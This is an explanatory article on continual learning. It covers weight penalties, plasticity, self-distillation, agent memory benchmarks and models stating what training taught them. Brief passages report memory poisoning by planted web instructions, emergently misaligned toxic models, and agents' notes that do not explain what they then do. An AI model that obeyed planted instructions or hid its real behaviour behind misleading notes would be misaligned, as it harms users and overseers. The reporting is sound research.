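Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a method that doesn't need the old data. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks:

loss = loss on the new task + sum over all weights of (λ/2 × importance × change²)

A weight's importance is an estimate of how sharply the old task's loss would rise if the weight moved. The number λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. Suppose λ is 1 and two weights each move by 1. If the first has an importance of 10 and the second has an importance of 0.1, their penalties are 5 and 0.05, so training will change the second weight much more readily.

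Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalising changes to every weight equally preserved the first task but kept the weights from changing enough to learn the second. With the importance-based penalty, the network learned many tasks in a row with only a modest rise in errors.

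They also trained networks on sets of ten Atari games, scored so that 10 meant playing all ten at human level or better. Networks trained the ordinary way never reached a score of 1, while networks trained with the penalty learned several games.

The two-weight network shows one limit of the method. Both weights matter equally to task A, so each has an importance of 1. If λ is 2, training on task B stops when the first weight reaches 2. The network then answers 3 on task A and 2 on task B, and both answers are wrong by 1. The formula penalises changes to each weight separately, even though raising one weight while lowering the other would leave task A unharmed.

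Larger networks have more weights to spare, but a long series of tasks gradually uses them up. According to *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the penalty for only two tasks, and researchers later questioned whether it suited more.

### Training a small part of the network

A developer can also freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. The most widely used method, LoRA, adds a correction built from two thin grids of numbers. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, and a typical correction to it might have 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Removing the correction restores the original model exactly.

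*Beyond Static Models*, a 2026 survey of continual learning in language models by Chen, Sun and colleagues, concludes that separate additions can nearly eliminate forgetting but often weaken transfer between tasks, making a skill stored in one addition less useful for learning the next. A person or program must also choose which addition to load. If a developer instead trains the same addition on one task after another, new training can overwrite earlier lessons, as it can in any other weights.

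### Staying close to the original model's answers

Users see a model's answers and not its weights, so a developer may prefer to limit how far the answers change. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over possible answers of (new probability × log(new probability / old probability))

Suppose a model answers a question "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. If training lowers "yes" to 80%, the divergence is 0.04, and if it lowers "yes" to 50%, the divergence is 0.51.

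Reinforcement learning seems to keep this divergence small even without a penalty. Wolfe summarises several 2025 studies that compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. In one study, a pretrained model with 7 billion weights learned seven tasks involving images and text without replaying old examples.

| Training | Average accuracy at the end | Average drop from the best score on each task |
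|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, one task after another | 54% | 10.4 points |
| Reinforcement learning, one task after another | 60% | 2.3 points |
| All seven tasks together | 62.9% | – |

The likely reason is that the two methods learn from different answers. The examples in supervised fine-tuning can include words to which the model assigned very low probability, and making those words likely can take large changes to the weights. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own current answers, which researchers call on-policy learning.

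Further experiments support this explanation. Removing the divergence penalty from reinforcement learning didn't increase forgetting, and supervised training on the model's own recent answers caused about as little forgetting as reinforcement learning did. In a small test problem, supervised training on data constructed to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting. The divergence on the new task predicted how much a model would forget, but the size of the weight changes did not.

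On-policy learning can't reward an answer that the model never gives. For example, a model that has never heard of a recent earthquake is unlikely to guess which towns it damaged. In another of the studies Wolfe describes, supervised fine-tuning also reached higher scores on the new task, though in some cases average accuracy on other tasks fell by nearly 30%.

### When a network can no longer learn

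None of these remedies guarantees that a network can keep learning. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues gave networks thousands of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. Every task had 1,200 training images, and the tasks didn't get harder. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, which has no intermediate layers, and sometimes worse. An earlier version of the study, Dohare's *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reported a fall in accuracy from 89% to 77%.

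Loss of plasticity differs from forgetting because the network fails to learn new tasks. Dohare and colleagues found that many units had become dormant, almost never producing a signal, and that others had become too similar to one another. Ordinary training often can't revive a dormant unit, because the gradient for its weights is zero or close to zero.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few of the least useful units as training goes on. After each ordinary update, the program revises its estimate of every unit's usefulness:

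new usefulness = 0.99 × old usefulness + 0.01 × size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

The program then finds the least useful unit that has existed long enough to be judged. It gives this unit new random incoming weights and sets the outgoing ones to zero, so that the new unit doesn't affect the network's answers at first. The new unit also gets a grace period, because its usefulness starts at zero and it would otherwise be replaced immediately. Replacements are rare. In one experiment, a layer of 512 units had about one every 200 updates.

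In that experiment, a network gradually learned to recognise 100 kinds of picture. With ordinary training, it ended up 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100. Continual backpropagation eliminated the gap.

Weight decay, a much older technique that keeps weights small, also helped. It let networks keep improving for at least 5,000 of the two-picture tasks.

Lampinen notes that some researchers blame loss of plasticity on the artificially sharp switches between tasks in these experiments. But Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk on a surface that never changed. It improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed. So sharp switches can't be the whole explanation, although the data the robot learned from still changed as its way of walking changed. Dohare and colleagues didn't test large language models because a systematic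 study would have cost too much.

### The case for agents that never stop learning

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, worked on the plasticity study and has since started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says the term "continual learning" should be unnecessary, because animals and people never have a separate training phase after which learning stops.

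Their main argument is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation that it has to keep updating. They think simulators have the same weakness and call synthetic training data "a big mistake". Similarly, no amount of earlier education can teach a new employee what the firm's customers will want next month.

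*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* presents a formal setting in which the agent is part of the environment, so it remains limited however large we build it.

Every part of Sutton's proposed design, Oak, would learn continually. According to the abstract for his NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*, each weight has its own learning rate, which the system also learns. This could protect old skills much as Kirkpatrick's penalty does, since a weight with a very low learning rate hardly changes.

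Oak would also build its own abstractions in five steps. A household robot might first form the feature "the door is open". It would then set itself the subtask of opening the door, learn how to do it, learn to predict the result, and use that prediction to plan a route through the house.

Sutton says in the interview that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, but the published experiments support a narrower claim. The two-picture tasks tested whether a network could learn each new pair, not whether it remembered earlier ones. In the experiment with 100 kinds of picture, the network kept training on the old kinds, so the experiment did not test whether it would remember them without that training.

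### The case that scale has changed the problem

Lampinen thinks the field spent too long studying forgetting, usually by training small networks on many tasks. Developers already train large language models in stages on very different data, from web pages to conversations to mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. If each stage destroyed what the previous one had taught, this process wouldn't work.

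Wider networks forget less, partly because different tasks tend to change different weights. Pretrained networks also forget less than untrained ones, and this advantage grows with size. Some apparently lost knowledge survives in a network's earlier layers, and developers can recover it by retraining only the output layer.

Lampinen thinks the weak point of language models is now cumulative learning, in which each lesson makes later ones easier. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, and learning it may even improve their understanding of the earlier ones. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, but they still don't learn a new field as efficiently and reliably as that much training might suggest.

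He suggests that developers could combine existing methods, letting a model write notes, retrieve them when needed and eventually train on them. Alternatively, he thinks they may have to remove the sharp division between context and weights, because changes in the brain last anywhere from milliseconds to a lifetime.

The success of staged training is limited evidence that a model could train every day without losing earlier skills. Developers choose the data for each stage, test the result, and can start again if something goes wrong. A model that trained every night on whatever its user had done that day would have none of these protections.

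### New domains and changing facts

Measurements on larger models partly support both sides. In the seven-task comparison, a pretrained model with 7 billion weights still lost 10 points after supervised fine-tuning, so pretraining doesn't prevent forgetting at that size. But reinforcement learning, also a standard method, avoided most of the loss without replay or extra units.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights. Some methods changed the weights, while others only rewrote instructions or notes. The study distinguished between entering a new domain, where the model should keep its old knowledge, and a change in a fact, where it should replace the old answer and leave everything else alone.

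The model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology, with 500 training examples for each of these new domains. Only a version of self-distillation, in which the model learns partly from its own predictions, left the model at or above its starting score in all three. A method that rewrote the model's instructions raised the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage.

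To find facts that had changed, the researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. They trained the model on those facts and also tested it on facts that hadn't changed. Self-distillation did badly, with its score on unchanged facts falling from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reinforcement learning was the best of the methods that changed the weights, with an average gain of 1.6 points on the changed facts and no comparable loss on the unchanged ones. Rewriting the instructions produced the highest score on changed facts, 0.24, but made answers about unchanged facts worse.

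The researchers call a failure to replace outdated knowledge "catastrophic memorizing". Self-distillation's result is partly due to their using the model from the previous stage as the teacher, which pulled the new model towards its old answers. A teacher given the updated article might have worked better. No method scored above 0.24 on the changed facts, so none taught the model most of the new information.

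In a third test, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their shares would rise. It trained on one year of reports at a time. With self-distillation, its accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, but its accuracy on the years it had already trained on stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The rise could be a sign of cumulative learning, but the result on past years makes it doubtful that the model learned anything general.

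These results don't settle the disagreement between Sutton and Lampinen. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that loss of plasticity may not appear over a few tasks, and the studies of large models used only a handful. The results are also of little use for understanding cumulative learning, because the three domains were deliberately unrelated. A better test would be to teach a large model hundreds of related lessons and measure whether the later ones became easier or harder to learn.

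### Training the context into the weights

A good language model can use a document in its context almost immediately. The main proposal for making such a lesson permanent is to let the model with the document teach the same model without it. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, call their version self-distillation fine-tuning. It has four steps:

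1. The "student", which is the model without the document, answers a question.
2. The "teacher" is a copy of the model that has the document in its context. It calculates how probable each possible next word would be at every point in the student's answer.
3. The training program measures the difference between the student's probabilities and the teacher's.
4. It adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference.

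Suppose the question is which regions an earthquake affected, and the student starts to name the wrong one. The teacher has the article in its input, so it gives that name a low probability and the right one a high probability. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Since the student learns from its own answers and the teacher is almost the same model, this should change the student less than imitating someone else's text would. In one test, the teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary fine-tuning.

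Shenfeld and colleagues tried to teach a model with 7 billion weights about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its original training data ended. They used Wikipedia articles totalling about 200,000 tokens. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Every detail correct | Correct but possibly incomplete | Indirect questions correct |
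|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No training, but the right article in the context | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Training on the articles themselves | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 100% | 98% |

The model trained by self-distillation did almost as well without the articles as the original model did with them. Its results on the indirect questions are especially encouraging, because Han and McClelland's fine-tuned models could repeat statements about chess players but not reverse them. In a separate experiment, a model learned three skills in a row by self-distillation and kept each one while learning the next, though Shenfeld and colleagues report that some loss of general abilities remains.

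Theoretical work also supports this. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of reasoning, that self-distillation preserves the ability to reach correct solutions to earlier tasks, while supervised fine-tuning overwrites solutions that conflict with the new training. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also find that self-distillation preserves earlier behaviour, provided the teacher is strong enough.

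Self-distillation needs more data than reading does. The set of questions and answers for ordinary fine-tuning was about five times as long as the articles, and training on the articles alone mostly failed. Self-distillation also took four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and used about 2.5 times as much computation.

Self-distillation also depends on how well the model already learns from context. On science questions, a model with 3 billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, while models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights did better by 4 and 7 points.

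Other researchers want models to update some of their weights while they read. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an online essay, describes two such designs from Google researchers. Titans has a memory network that changes its weights when the input is surprising. Hope has several blocks that update at different speeds, so the faster ones can pick up new information while the slower ones keep older information. In one test, a model learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. It largely lost the first language when it relied on context alone, but kept nearly all of it when it had memory that updated at three speeds.

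The largest models in these experiments had about 8 billion weights. Each user would need a separate set of changing weights, which is a practical obstacle because companies now save money by running many users' requests through the same weights at once.

### What happens to the written lesson

Moving a lesson from the context into the weights makes it harder to inspect and correct. Before training, anyone could read the articles about the 2025 disasters, and an editor could correct a wrong place name in seconds. Training spreads that information over billions of numbers, so correcting the name means training the model again and checking that nothing else has changed. The July study suggests that unintended changes are a real risk.

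The original articles record only what the developer meant to teach, so keeping them is of limited help in checking what the model learned. The model got every detail right on 89% of the questions, and nobody could identify the other 11% by rereading the articles.

The model may also learn things that the lesson didn't contain. Some of Shenfeld and colleagues' models picked up the teacher's habit of beginning answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", although they had been given no text. The researchers mostly removed this habit by ignoring the first few words of each answer during training, but a less obvious habit could easily go unnoticed.

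The trained model can still put some of what it learned into words, since it can answer questions about the disasters. But its answers are new statements that someone has to check against its behaviour ("Getting a model to state what training taught it, and testing the statement"). When a lesson stays in the context, people can read the same text that the model uses, although the model may still misunderstand it.

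## Carrying lessons forward in written notes

A system can also keep a lesson without changing its weights, by writing it down. Its harness then puts the note back into the context when it seems relevant to a later task. GPT-6 Astra kept such notes within a single game, while other systems keep them from one task to the next.

### From an attempt to a note

Suppose an agent has to answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent gets an early question about headphones wrong by a factor of 100. It reviews its queries, works out why, and writes a note that "electronics prices are in cents". For a later question about cameras, the software finds the note and adds it to the context, so the agent doesn't have to rediscover the rule. Halfway through, someone reorganises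 the database, and the agent has to revise its notes.

*Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, a 2026 survey, describes this cycle formally. At each step, the model's output depends on the current input and any text the software retrieves. Afterwards the agent can store new text, or summarise, link or delete old notes.

An agent can keep a raw record of every query and result, which preserves all the detail but takes up a lot of context. It can instead write a general rule, which is short and can apply to new cases but may be wrong or too broad. When a new lesson contradicts an old one, the agent can replace the old note, keep both with their dates, or write down when each applies. Replacing the old note keeps the notes tidy, but if the new lesson is wrong, the agent has deleted the evidence against it.

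How agents retrieve notes matters as much as how they write them. In an experiment described in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), agents repaired code over 12 rounds and wrote down skills as they went. Even when the stored skills stayed the same, a skill that helped with one kind of repair could raise or lower overall performance, depending on which tasks the agents could retrieve it for. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that notes move the problem of forgetting to retrieval instead of solving it. New training can overwrite an old skill in a model's weights. Adding notes leaves the old ones intact but can crowd them out of the search results, which affects the agent in much the same way.

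### Subtracting what the system could already do

An agent that answers the fortieth question well may have learned from the first 39, or it may have been good with databases all along. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running the same system on the same tasks twice, once with its memory and once starting afresh each time:

gain = average score with memory − average score without memory

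Suppose a strong system scores 0.50 with memory and 0.45 without it, while a weaker system scores 0.30 with memory and 0.10 without it. Memory raises the strong system's score by 0.05 and the weaker system's by 0.20, so the weaker system learned four times as much, although the strong system is still the better one to use today.

A system that starts near the maximum has little room to improve, so Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room it had:

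normalised gain = gain / (maximum score − score without memory)

If the maximum is 1, the strong system achieved 0.05/0.55, or 9%, of its possible improvement, and the weaker one 0.20/0.90, or 22%.

The measure works only if the model can learn something from the tasks that it could not have learned in pretraining. The benchmark, released in June 2026, has six sequences of related tasks, and two or three experts in the field reviewed each one.

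| Field | Number of tasks | What an agent can learn along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 19 | How one codebase is organised |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including those currently silent |
| Patient survival | 20 | How to combine studies that record different variables |
| Database questions | 40 | What the tables and codes mean, before and after a reorganisation |
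| Poker | 120 | The weaknesses of an opponent with a fixed strategy |
| Furniture sales | 12 | How sales grow in different stores |

A system can gain a lot from memory and still perform poorly. In the survival task, the system with the largest gain of all 12 also had the lowest score with memory, because its score without memory was even lower.

Some later tests leave out the subtraction. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. Agents keep their notes and skills between levels while their weights stay fixed. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. These scores measure how well the agents did the work, but a capable agent with no memory might have passed many of the same levels.

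### Plain history against purpose-built memory

The simplest systems that Asawa and colleagues tested kept the whole history of earlier tasks in the context. Other systems used a notepad that the model rewrote at every turn. Still others used Mem0, which extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, or ACE, which updates a "playbook" of lessons after each task. Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents, kept a single conversation and summarised it when it grew too long.

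The table gives each system's score and normalised gain as percentages. A score of zero means the system performed as well as GPT-5.4 without memory. The last column comes from the leaderboard on the *Continual Learning Bench* page of Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark. In late November the leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, with revised figures.

| Memory | Model | Score, June | Gain, June | Gain, November |
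|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | 24.1 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | 22.4 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 18.9 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6 | 12.0 |
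| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 15.6 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that just keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. This is clearly true of ACE, which was also the most expensive system at $63 a run. It is less clear for Mem0. With the same model, Mem0's gain equalled that of plain history in June and exceeded it by November, although its score stayed lower. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did better than the history.

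The gains are also less certain than they look, because each system had only one run without memory. In poker, GPT-5.4 starting afresh won from 81 to 142 points, depending on which of four empty kinds of memory it was attached to. The safest reading is that the extra machinery did not reliably help over sequences of 12 to 120 tasks, most of which fit in the context.

The same notepad memory can help a model in one field and hurt it in another. Sonnet 4.6 made the best sales forecasts of any system when it had the notepad, which raised its total from 4.3 to 10.1 out of 12. In poker, the notepad cut its winnings from 317 to 115.

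Asawa and colleagues also split each gain into two parts. The gain on the first task after a change in conditions measures how much a system carries over from before, and the gain on later tasks measures how well it adapts. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most, but full history and Claude Code adapted better. Both ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history carried over almost nothing.

In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) studied the same balance by controlling how the tasks were related. They designed some sequences so that later tasks could reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, and left this to chance in others. The controlled sequences showed more clearly which memory designs could adapt, while the uncontrolled ones hardly distinguished between designs. On uncontrolled sequences and held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes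 did harm. A developer who tests a memory system only on closely related tasks could easily miss this.

Newer models may gain mostly speed from keeping their earlier work. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents series of machine learning problems, with 30 minutes per problem. After a quarter of the time, agents that kept their earlier work led those starting afresh by 24 points on a 100-point scale, but by the deadline the lead was 1.2 points. Sonnet 4.6's final solutions were 7.6 points better with earlier work, while those of the much stronger Opus 5 were 0.9 points worse, perhaps because it could already find good solutions unaided. Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs.

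### Overreacting, ignoring and clinging

One common failure is to learn too much from the latest case. In the sales task, an agent scored 0.945 and decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, so it changed its forecast to almost no growth for five years. After scoring 0.936 on the next attempt, it decided that it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of about 16% a year. Large reversals after small score changes are a sign of this problem.

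Luck can have the same effect. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, gave 11 models a log showing that one of two tools was clearly more reliable. In a previous run, the better tool had failed by chance, and the model had written a lesson about it. A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run, with the log in view. It picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. Five of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5, showed little or no effect, and the effect was much smaller when the log included a statement that failures were independent of one another. Telling the model writing the lesson to judge the decision by what was known beforehand cut the 11.6% rate to 7.5%. Using the same writing instructions after successes and failures, and allowing the model to say that nothing needed to change, cut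 it to 3.1%.

Agents also leave useful notes unread. In the survival task, one agent had seen relevant variables in earlier studies and had relevant notes. But at the fifteenth study, it decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups didn't apply to the current data and submitted the same estimates for all of them. This problem is easy to spot when an agent gives identical answers to different questions.

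Wrong beliefs can persist for a long time, especially when they are built into something that mostly works. Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), in *No Reset*, had agents carry out up to 40 tasks in one session. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. It reused the script, so later tasks had the same limit. Across the sessions, scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked they had found every record. The two kinds of script may have served different tasks, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

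### Notes that get worse with rewriting

Rewriting notes as evidence comes in can keep them short, but it can also make a model much less accurate. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this with 19 coloured-grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. The model then worked through the puzzles repeatedly with the correct solutions available, updating its notes after each puzzle. Its accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 100% to about 54%. When it instead wrote its notes from all the puzzles together, accuracy stayed at 100%.

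Testing only puzzles that a model has already solved can exaggerate a decline, since some of those successes may have been lucky. In a more convincing repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy was 58.5% without notes and 38.5% after ten rounds of updating them.

Zhang and colleagues found three causes. The models combined lessons from different kinds of puzzle, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and, when all the examples were alike, wrote rules that fitted only those examples. They then changed what an update was allowed to do:

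| How GPT-5.4 kept its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only added notes, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes but never rewrote them | 64.0% |
| Only added notes, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw records and wrote no general lessons | 76.6% |

Hiding the earlier notes helped because mistakes in them had been affecting the new notes. Deleting notes was mostly harmless because a deleted lesson can't cause mistakes.

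Letting a stronger model manage its own notes did not prevent the decline. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without notes. With them, it reached 80% but fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without notes to 58% with them, then fell to 48%, which was still better than without notes.

Keeping every raw record isn't a lasting solution either, because the records eventually outgrow the context and can lower performance even before then. When Froger and colleagues let agents on programming tasks keep up to 900,000 tokens of history, GPT-5.4 scored 4.3 points lower than when it started each task afresh, and Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 points lower. With a limit of 200,000 tokens and summaries of anything older, both lost less than a point. They also found that summarising very frequently lowered accuracy on personal assistant tasks. Length alone may not explain the drop with long histories, since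 accuracy changed by less than 4 points when Zhang and colleagues padded the context to about 790,000 tokens. Old work that looks relevant may be more distracting than padding.

### Testing a lesson before keeping it

A more careful agent could treat each lesson as a hypothesis. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) require every proposed note to specify when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect, and how to check for that result. The agent then temporarily tries out the note on three sets of tasks.

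Suppose the database agent wrote the overly broad lesson "prices are in cents". The first set contains cases where the lesson should help, such as questions about cameras. The second contains possible counterexamples, such as questions about books, and here the lesson fails. The third contains questions the agent already answers correctly, to check whether the lesson makes it get any of them wrong. The agent keeps a lesson only if it helps enough on the first set and does little harm on the other two. If the lesson fails only in recognisable cases, the agent gets one chance to narrow it, for example to electronics.

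Tang and colleagues found that broad lessons did much more harm than specific ones, and that narrowing could fix many of the harmful ones. With the full procedure, 3.6% of the notes that agents kept were harmful. The method needs similar tasks with answers that a program can check. A database provides these easily, but the method can't test a lesson about negotiating with a client, because nobody can rerun the meeting.

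### Whether the note is behind the behaviour

An agent can write a sensible lesson and then improve for unrelated reasons, so a readable note does not necessarily explain what the agent does next.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested this by scrambling the notes in agents' memories, replacing them with irrelevant ones, or filling the space with meaningless symbols. Similar changes to raw records of past attempts usually lowered success a good deal, but changes to summarised lessons made little difference, even when the agent had nothing else to go on. In one set of web tasks, removing the lessons altogether lowered success, but replacing them with symbols such as "%$#&" hardly did, so having a block of text there apparently helped, whatever it contained.

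They give three reasons: many lessons were too vague to act on, the models relied more on the current situation, and some tasks required nothing beyond what the models could already do. Most of the tests measured how often an agent succeeded, so they could have missed a note's effect on how it worked.

Notes clearly affect behaviour in some cases. In Nakayashiki's experiment, the sessions differed only in the note they read, so the note must have caused the extra bad choices. Qin and colleagues gave agents either summaries of their own earlier experiments on energy forecasting or summaries from an unrelated field. The relevant summaries gave three of the four models a better first solution, but slowed those models' later improvement and had little consistent effect on the final result.

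An inspector can at least easily test whether a written note guides the agent. For example, they can change "cents" to "dollars" in the note "electronics prices are in cents" and see whether the agent's answers change.

### Whether notes are enough

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* that an agent with fixed weights is like a person who has to look up every lesson in a diary. The person may do well with the diary, but without it they are as inexperienced as on the first day. The paper cites research on physics students, in which beginners grouped problems by appearance ("inclined planes") and experts by principle ("conservation of energy"). On this view, expertise is a change in how someone understands a problem, and more diary entries don't produce it.

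They also give a mathematical argument. Suppose a field has 100 basic ideas, and the agent must learn what happens when any two are combined. There are 4,950 pairs. The agent gets a pair right if its notes contain that pair, and 60% of the time otherwise. To be right 90% of the time overall, it needs notes on a share s of the pairs, where:

s + (1 − s) × 0.6 = 0.9

The answer is 75%, or about 3,700 pairs. If one simple rule governs all the combinations, training the weights could find it from far fewer examples.

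The argument depends on the 60% staying fixed. If the model works out the rule from a few examples and writes it down, one note can cover all 4,950 pairs, and Xu and colleagues accept that their result no longer applies. They also note that nobody has yet compared the two approaches on leading models with equal computing power. The weakness they describe is most serious when the model can't find or state the rule, as with the saxophone or the diagonal boundary between tilted lines. Notes can still hold examples of such skills, but the examples use up the context.

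People pass on law, medicine and engineering largely in words, which is the best argument for relying on written notes. But readers usually absorb the lesson, so they don't have to keep going back to the text. Chopra's students sorted the creatures without being able to look back at the chat, and a doctor who had to consult a textbook before every decision would be very slow.

Training a model on notes does not always achieve the same thing. In *Externalise the Memory* (2026), an agent with a searchable store of past experience succeeded in 49% of its attempts. Training that experience into the weights brought the success rate back to about that of an agent with no memory. Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation worked much better, so the method and the material both matter. Xu and colleagues themselves consider notes right for information that is likely to change or that someone may need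 to inspect or delete. But they warn that if an agent saves text automatically, a malicious instruction on one web page could affect every later session.

The lessons can also stay in text while the model is trained to handle them better. Froger and colleagues gave a model with 30 billion weights a long record of earlier work, then used reinforcement learning on six further tasks, rewarding it for each result and for the effect on later tasks. They tested it on programming, which it had not practised. Its score fell by 6.0 points when it worked in one long session instead of starting each task afresh, compared with 21.9 points for a model trained on the same kind of data one task at a time. The first model also tested its code more than twice as often, and so relied less on assumptions left over from earlier tasks.

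## Getting a model to state what training taught it, and testing the statement

A developer can read a lesson that a model keeps in notes, but not one trained into its weights. The simplest way to find out what the model learned in training is to ask it. The answer may be true, or it may be a plausible guess, like the guesses people make to explain their own choices.

### Asking the model

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans introduced a test for this, called ArticulateRules, in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024). A model labels strings of five words as true or false according to a hidden rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'", and then has to state the rule. They counted a statement as faithful if it accurately described the model's labels on a wide range of new strings, including strings altered by misspelling, capitalising or translating a word.

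With labelled examples in the context, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time and GPT-3 7% of the time, on the three kinds of rule that each model applied best. After fine-tuning, GPT-3 labelled at least 95% of strings correctly for ten kinds of rule, but when asked to state 200 of these rules, it got none right. After further training on correct explanations, it still scored zero on seven of the ten kinds. GPT-3 was also bad at stating rules before the fine-tuning, so this is weak evidence about knowledge in weights generally. It does show that a model can apply a one-line rule almost perfectly without being able to state it.

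GPT-3.5 did better the same year. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned it on thousands of statements about how far "City 50337" was from well-known cities. City 50337 was Paris, but none of the statements identified it. They then asked the model to name the city, with none of the statements in its context and no chance to reason in writing. Across five hidden cities tested this way, it was right 56% of the time on average. They also trained it on the inputs and outputs of unnamed functions. It could then write code for most of the simple ones, including "add 883", but had trouble with those that combined multiplication and addition.

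A model might answer "x + 14" for every function and sometimes be right. To check for this, Treutlein and colleagues counted how often the model gave the same answer when asked about the other functions. It gave the correct definition of a function more often than such guessing could explain.

Models can also describe habits. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, never on descriptions of it, then asked the models about themselves. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), one model trained on insecure computer code could state "The code I write is insecure". *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of Betley and colleagues' questions had a fixed format or measured the probability the model gave to a word the researchers had already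 chosen, such as "risky". Such tests are easier for a model than describing a habit without cues.

A model's description of its own behaviour can change when the behaviour does. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which made it toxic in unrelated conversations. They then trained it on data that reversed the effect. The model rated itself as significantly more harmful while it was toxic than it did before or afterwards.

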